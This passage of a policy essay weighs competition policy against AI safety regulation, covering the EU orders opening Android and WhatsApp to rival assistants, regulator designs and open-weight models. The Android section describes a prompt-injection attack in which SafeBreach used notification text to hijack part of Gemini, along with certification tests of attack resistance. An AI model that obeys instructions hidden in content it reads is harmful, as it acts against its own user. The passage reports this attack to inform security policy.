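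Verification is harder still. In the third step of his plan, Amodei describes four levels of international agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compares to the American and Soviet agreements on missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. The New Indian Express concludes that a speed limit would need instruments nobody has built.

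That is a good reason not to rely on an agreement with China yet. It is a weaker argument against slowing down at home, because a country with a lead can give up part of it and speed up again if the gap becomes too small. The US can also start with agreements that are easier to keep. In November Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline does not require either side to measure the other's progress.

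### An agreement in place of a rule

When the exemption was requested, the United States had no binding federal safety law for frontier models. The federal government asked to review the most powerful models before release but did not plan to publish how it would assess them, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Amodei asked for a law in June, permission to coordinate in September, and a law again in November. By his own account, a rule could achieve the agreement's purpose better.

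This sequence fits the view that competition policy and safety regulation are complements. When no rule limits a race between developers, a strict ban on agreements between rivals may block a slowdown that would make the public safer. The ban does not reduce safety if a rule already makes every developer wait, and it still stops the companies from fixing prices. Stronger safety rules therefore raise the benefit of enforcing competition law.

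One dispute cannot prove this explanation, however. The lack of a law was not new in September, whereas the July accident, the faster pace of research and Anthropic's plan to sell shares were all recent, and any of them could explain the timing. The companies also faced binding rules in the EU, which had been able to enforce its AI Act against them since August. They asked for an exemption anyway, perhaps because the Act requires them to reduce risks but sets no limit on speed. If Congress passes a law like the one Amodei proposed in November, the explanation will look much stronger if the companies stop asking for an exemption, and Ferguson's suspicion will look better founded if they keep asking.

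## How agencies have tried to serve both goals

If Congress passes a safety law for frontier AI, some agency will have to enforce it alongside the antitrust laws, and safety and competition will sometimes conflict. A test that protects the public may keep small developers out of the market, and an order that helps them compete may weaken a security measure. Governments have dealt with similar conflicts in several ways, in AI and in older industries. No controlled study has compared the results, so the evidence is mostly a record of what agencies did and what went wrong.

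### Regulators that consult one another

The UK assigns the two goals to different regulators and relies on them to talk to each other. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the privacy regulator and the communications regulator set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the next year. The forum has a small staff and a yearly work plan but no legal powers. Its members have jointly studied how to audit algorithms. In a pilot that began in April 2024, they also gave joint informal advice to businesses whose AI products raised questions for at least two of them.

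Two of the members had to settle a conflict over advertising. Google planned to stop its Chrome browser from accepting third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. The privacy regulator wanted less tracking, but Google's advertising rivals feared that the change would hurt them more than Google. In 2022 the CMA accepted binding promises from Google not to design the change in its own favour, and supervised them with the privacy regulator's advice. Google gave up the plan in 2025. The regulators had avoided giving contradictory orders, but users did not get the extra privacy, and it is unclear how much the supervision contributed to that.

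None of the forum's members is responsible for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, is part of a government department and is not a member of the forum.

The CMA made a similar distinction when it reviewed foundation models, the general-purpose models that other AI products are built on. When it announced the review in May 2023, it listed safety and security among the important questions about AI but left them to the government and other regulators. Its report that September proposed principles for the market, including access to chips and data, a choice between open and closed models, and accountability for what companies offer consumers. The report did cover false and misleading answers, because these harm a product's users.

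By 2024 the CMA was more worried about partnerships between large technology companies and AI start-ups. The Centre for European Reform's *Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI* criticised the CMA for not explaining why it had picked some deals for scrutiny, such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and not others, such as Google's. The CMA closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025 after finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. It has since moved on to how AI products reach users. According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), a draft rule would make Google offer users of Android and Chrome a choice of AI assistants as well as search engines.

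Three economists wrote in May 2026 that no competition authority had yet analysed safety systematically. The authorities' main statements on AI are consistent with this. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* explains that in 2024 a group that advises the European Commission on digital competition discussed whether AI would make markets less open and less fair. The American, British and EU authorities came closer to addressing safety in a joint statement that July, when they promised to scrutinise any claim that making AI products work together requires sacrificing privacy or security. A dominant company may well use safety as an excuse, but the statement does not mention the possibility that competition itself makes developers careless.

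In *Crafting the Regulatory Ecosystem for AI*, Cunha Rodrigues (2025), who heads the Portuguese competition authority, called for far more coordination between competition policy and other policies.

### One agency with two duties

The FTC handles both competition and consumer protection, with a bureau for each. By law, it can act against a practice as unfair if the practice causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The same commissioners vote on both kinds of case, so they make the trade-off between the two goals themselves.

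New commissioners can weigh the two goals differently. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving users the means to produce fake reviews, and barred the company from selling such a tool. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation too much. But the agency can also pursue both goals at once. In the autumn of 2026 it was investigating AI companies over dangers to consumers while its chair warned against letting them coordinate.

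The FTC's powers are better suited to deceptive products than to products that could cause a catastrophe. The agency usually acts after a product is on sale, and the definition of unfairness concerns injury to consumers, so it doesn't cover harm to bystanders well.

British bank regulation puts safety ahead of competition. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has to keep banks safe and sound. Since 2014 it has also had a secondary objective to facilitate effective competition, as far as reasonably possible, while it pursues safety. In 2016 it and the Financial Conduct Authority set up a unit to help new banks. Large banks also had an advantage over small ones because banks that calculated risk with their own models could hold far less capital against a low-risk mortgage than small banks that used the standard formula. In 2017 the regulator began to allow for this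 when it decided how much extra capital each bank needed.

New banks such as Monzo and Starling have since won millions of customers, though smartphones and cheaper software may explain most of that. In 2021 the regulator told new banks to plan how they would close down in an orderly way if they failed. This combines the goals sensibly in banking, because the regulator can admit riskier newcomers if their failure would do little damage. The same approach would not work for an AI developer whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

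AI regulators could also rank safety above competition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two testing schemes would each catch 90% of dangerous models, but developers would each pay $10 million a year under the first and 0.2% of their annual revenue under the second. A regulator with only a safety duty would have no reason to prefer either. A secondary competition duty would lead it to choose the second, which costs a developer with revenue of $50 million only $100,000. If the first scheme caught 91%, however, the regulator would face a harder choice, because a strict ranking favours safety even when the gain is tiny and the harm to competition is large.

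### Two American warnings

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s critics accused it of playing down safety problems, including its own researchers' doubts about the emergency cooling of reactors. In 1974 Congress abolished it and split its work between a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a separate research agency. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

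The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote aviation as well as to keep it safe. In May 1996 a plane operated by ValuJet, a fast-growing low-fare airline, crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Months earlier, FAA staff had recommended that the agency consider requiring the airline to requalify for its licence. Congress narrowed the duty to promote aviation that autumn, although the FAA still has to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

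That change did not make the FAA independent enough. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf, while the company was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed, among other things, commercial pressure at Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA.

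Promoting an industry is different from promoting competition within it. An agency that wants an industry to grow has a reason to overlook the faults of its biggest companies, while a competition authority has a reason to look for them. These cases are therefore a strong argument against asking an AI safety regulator to help its country win the AI race, but a weaker argument against asking it to promote competition.

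### Opening Android to rival assistants

The EU's Digital Markets Act includes a safety exception in its competition rule. The Act covers very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies free access to the operating system features that its own products use. The gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of the system, but it must justify them. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* reports that the Commission decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services as such. The Act therefore applies to AI mainly through the platforms that AI runs on.

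Google's Android operating system is the biggest test so far. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* reports that about 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. Google's assistant, Gemini, can wake when it hears a phrase, read the screen and operate other apps, while assistants that users install themselves mostly cannot. The think tank Bruegel (2026) argued that regulation is needed here because most people carry only one phone, so a company without access to that phone cannot serve them. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open 11 features to rivals, nearly all by 1 August 2027.

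An assistant with such access is an attractive target for criminals. They can hide instructions in a message, and an assistant that reads the message may follow them. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) describes how the security company SafeBreach used the text of notifications to hijack part of Gemini without installing a malicious app. Google fixed the problem in November 2025. The order will let rival assistants read notifications too, along with text messages and whatever is on the screen.

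The Commission's first draft, in April, would have done little to prevent such attacks. After Google and others commented, the Commission added safeguards to this order and to a second one, which makes Google share anonymised search data with competitors.

| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who may check rival assistants | Only neutral third parties, and only for apps in Google's store | Google and outside bodies that it approves, for five of the 11 features |
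| Deadline for most Android features | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Smallest group in which a search user can be hidden | 50 people | 1,000 people |
| Minimum size of a company that receives search data | None | 50,000 monthly users in the EU |

The five features that may require a certificate include operating other apps, changing the phone's settings and making suggestions based on what the user is doing. Google can test whether an assistant asks before it does something irreversible, avoids leaking data, and resists attacks that would make it act against its user. Gemini has to meet the same conditions. The other six features require no certificate, even though one of them is continuous access to the microphone and camera. Users must still consent, and Google can ask the Commission to move a feature to the restricted list.

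Users can also choose to let in an assistant that has no certificate. This limits Google's power over its competitors, but a criminal could talk a victim into agreeing.

Google complains that the order does too little for security. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said the order would give outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions". Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that the order leaves Google too much control. Google writes the certification criteria, and a condition such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" has no obvious threshold. In an earlier decision on Apple's devices, the Commission had insisted that a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits from access. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that the Commission became more flexible because it considers AI agents riskier than the devices in that case.

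Garages that inspected cars passed too many of them because the drivers were their customers. Google, by contrast, has an incentive to fail applicants, because it gains if a competing assistant is rejected. To counter this, the order gives Google four weeks to assess each application, provides for appeals, and forbids Google from setting stricter conditions than those for Gemini. A public testing body would solve the problem more directly, but the EU would first have to build one. The European Commission names privacy and cybersecurity law as the rules that continue to protect users, and does not mention the AI Act, which it also enforces.

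Google appealed on 29 September. Its competition director said the order would "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Anews, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*, 2026). Google has also asked the court for a temporary suspension, though Macfarlanes notes that this request seems to concern only the search data, and that in the only earlier case the court refused to suspend duties under the Act. If Google wins on security grounds, other gatekeepers will find it easier to resist such orders. No assistant has been through certification yet, so there is no evidence on whether certification will keep out dangerous assistants or only Google's competitors.

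### Why Europe went without Apple's new Siri

In June 2026, Apple responded to the same duty by announcing that Siri AI, its new assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple said the DMA would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". It had proposed to give rival assistants access through an intermediary, over an 18-month transition period, according to PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*.

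The Commission replied that Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026) reports that the Commission refused because the exemption would have given Siri an advantage over other assistants on the iPhone. The two sides were still giving different accounts in mid-August, according to Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026). Without seeing the proposal, outsiders cannot tell whether Apple's intermediary would have been fair and secure.

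MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) points out that Google, by contrast, launched Gemini on Android first and dealt with the rules afterwards. Even counting only from the date of the order, Gemini will have had more than a year's head start by the time rivals get the same access. Apple, which negotiated first, had nothing to offer European users. Slow enforcement of a competition rule can therefore increase the first-mover advantage the rule is supposed to reduce.

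### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

The Commission moved faster against Meta, using ordinary competition law. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would ban rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, leaving only its own. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026. In March Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said was too high for them to sustain. On 9 June the Commission told Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days, as Telegraph India's *European Union orders Meta to open WhatsApp to OpenAI* reports. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

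Safety played no visible part in the dispute. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists the arguments the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee restored real access. A chatbot that answers messages can do less damage than an assistant that operates a whole phone, so an order without a certification scheme is easier to defend for WhatsApp than for Android.

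A safety argument would have faced a precedent from 1991, when an EU court ruled against Hilti, the dominant maker of nail guns. Hilti had tried to keep other makers' nails out of its guns, saying that those nails were dangerous. The court reasoned that British authorities already enforced product safety law and that it was not a dominant company's job to remove products it considered unsafe. This reasoning makes sense for nails, but for AI it protects the public only if a safety regulator can deal with a dangerous assistant once competition law has let it in.

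### Open-weight models

Competition authorities have mostly welcomed open-weight models. FTC staff wrote in July 2024 that such models could encourage innovation, lower costs and give customers more choice. The Centre for European Reform points out that a start-up can adapt an existing model instead of building its own.

Removing such a model's safeguards can be cheap. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

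The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, has weighed the two goals together, though it is not a competition authority. In July 2024 it compared the benefits of open-weight models for competition and research with their risks, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

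That was a reasonable judgement about the models of 2024, but it needs regular revision. By April 2026 Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos because of the model's hacking skills, and an open-weight model with the same skills would be a much harder case. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so a government that supports open weights to promote competition has more reason to test the most capable open-weight models before release than to test a service that the developer can switch off.

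### Industry standards under public supervision

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, and Blair Levin, its former chief of staff, want AI companies to write safety standards together under a public agency's supervision. In Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), they argue that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest participant and nobody enforces it. (The White House accord of 2026 is also voluntary.) Their scheme would involve civil society as well as companies, reward companies that exceed the minimum, and include inspections and penalties.

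They take two American bodies as models. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, and the federal securities regulator supervises it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes standards to prevent blackouts, and the federal energy regulator can approve them or send them back. These standards were voluntary until Congress changed the law in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada.

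Both models have failed in ways that matter for AI. In the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange kept their profit margins high by avoiding certain prices. The industry body that was supposed to police them, a predecessor of today's authority, did too little to stop this, and the securities regulator formally reprimanded the body in 1996. An AI standards body could fail in the same way if its members used safety meetings to protect their profits.

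The problem in electricity was delay. After a cold spell in 2011, officials recommended that power stations prepare better for winter, but preparation remained largely voluntary. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power to millions of homes in Texas, and more than 200 people died. Binding winter standards came only after that storm. A standards body whose members pay for each new standard has a reason to wait, and delay would be worse in AI, where models change within months.

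Wheeler and Levin want the FTC and the Department of Justice to state that companies may cooperate on safety as long as it does not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition. That condition rules out an agreement to slow AI development.

### The case against intervening at all

Pryor (2025) argues in *What happens when digital competition policy meets AI?* that authorities have often intervened in digital markets on faulty economic assumptions, with unintended consequences. He warns that repeating these mistakes in frontier AI could undermine its safe development. The racing models support part of this concern, because splitting a leading developer in two might make the race closer.

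Others see concentration as the greater danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that competition would keep the American AI industry from depending on a single kind of technology and make the country more resilient to surprises. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* says that as the large online platforms became dominant, they left the public to bear more of the harm to privacy and to children. The Civitas Institute thinks that a competitive market can produce safe AI if customers understand the risks of each product, and that customers increasingly understand them. This is a good argument about faults that hurt customers, but such a market would offer little protection to bystanders.

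The reply is strongest for the orders authorities have actually issued. The Android and WhatsApp orders make it harder for a platform's owner to lock in users by favouring its own assistant, without creating a new frontier developer. Less lock-in may mean a smaller first-mover advantage, which makes a race less likely in the release game by Choi and colleagues. Pryor's warning would apply more strongly to an order that made a leading developer give competitors its most capable models, or to a break-up in a country without safety rules.

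The table compares the designs.

| Design | Who decides when the goals clash | What information the agencies share | Known failure or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regulators that consult (UK forum) | Each regulator, within its own powers | Plans and research, and confidential data where the law allows | No member is responsible for catastrophic AI risk |
| One agency with two duties (FTC) | The commissioners | Both bureaus report to the same commissioners | New leaders can reverse a decision, as with Rytr |
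| Safety first, competition second (UK bank regulator) | Parliament, in advance | The same staff can use bank data for both duties | Little proof that the duty itself brought in new banks |
| Safety regulator that promotes its industry (Atomic Energy Commission, FAA before 1996) | The agency, internally | Everything is in one agency | Critics and staff raised safety problems that the agency was slow to address |
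| Access order with security conditions (Android) | The Commission and the courts, though Google runs the certification | Google must give the Commission evidence for its restrictions | Google helps to judge its own competitors |
| Access order without new security conditions (WhatsApp) | The Commission and the courts | Evidence from Meta and the complainants | No visible assessment of safety |
| Industry standards under supervision (finance, electricity) | The public supervisor | Companies report to the industry body, and the supervisor can inspect it | Tolerance of collusion on Nasdaq, and late winter standards |
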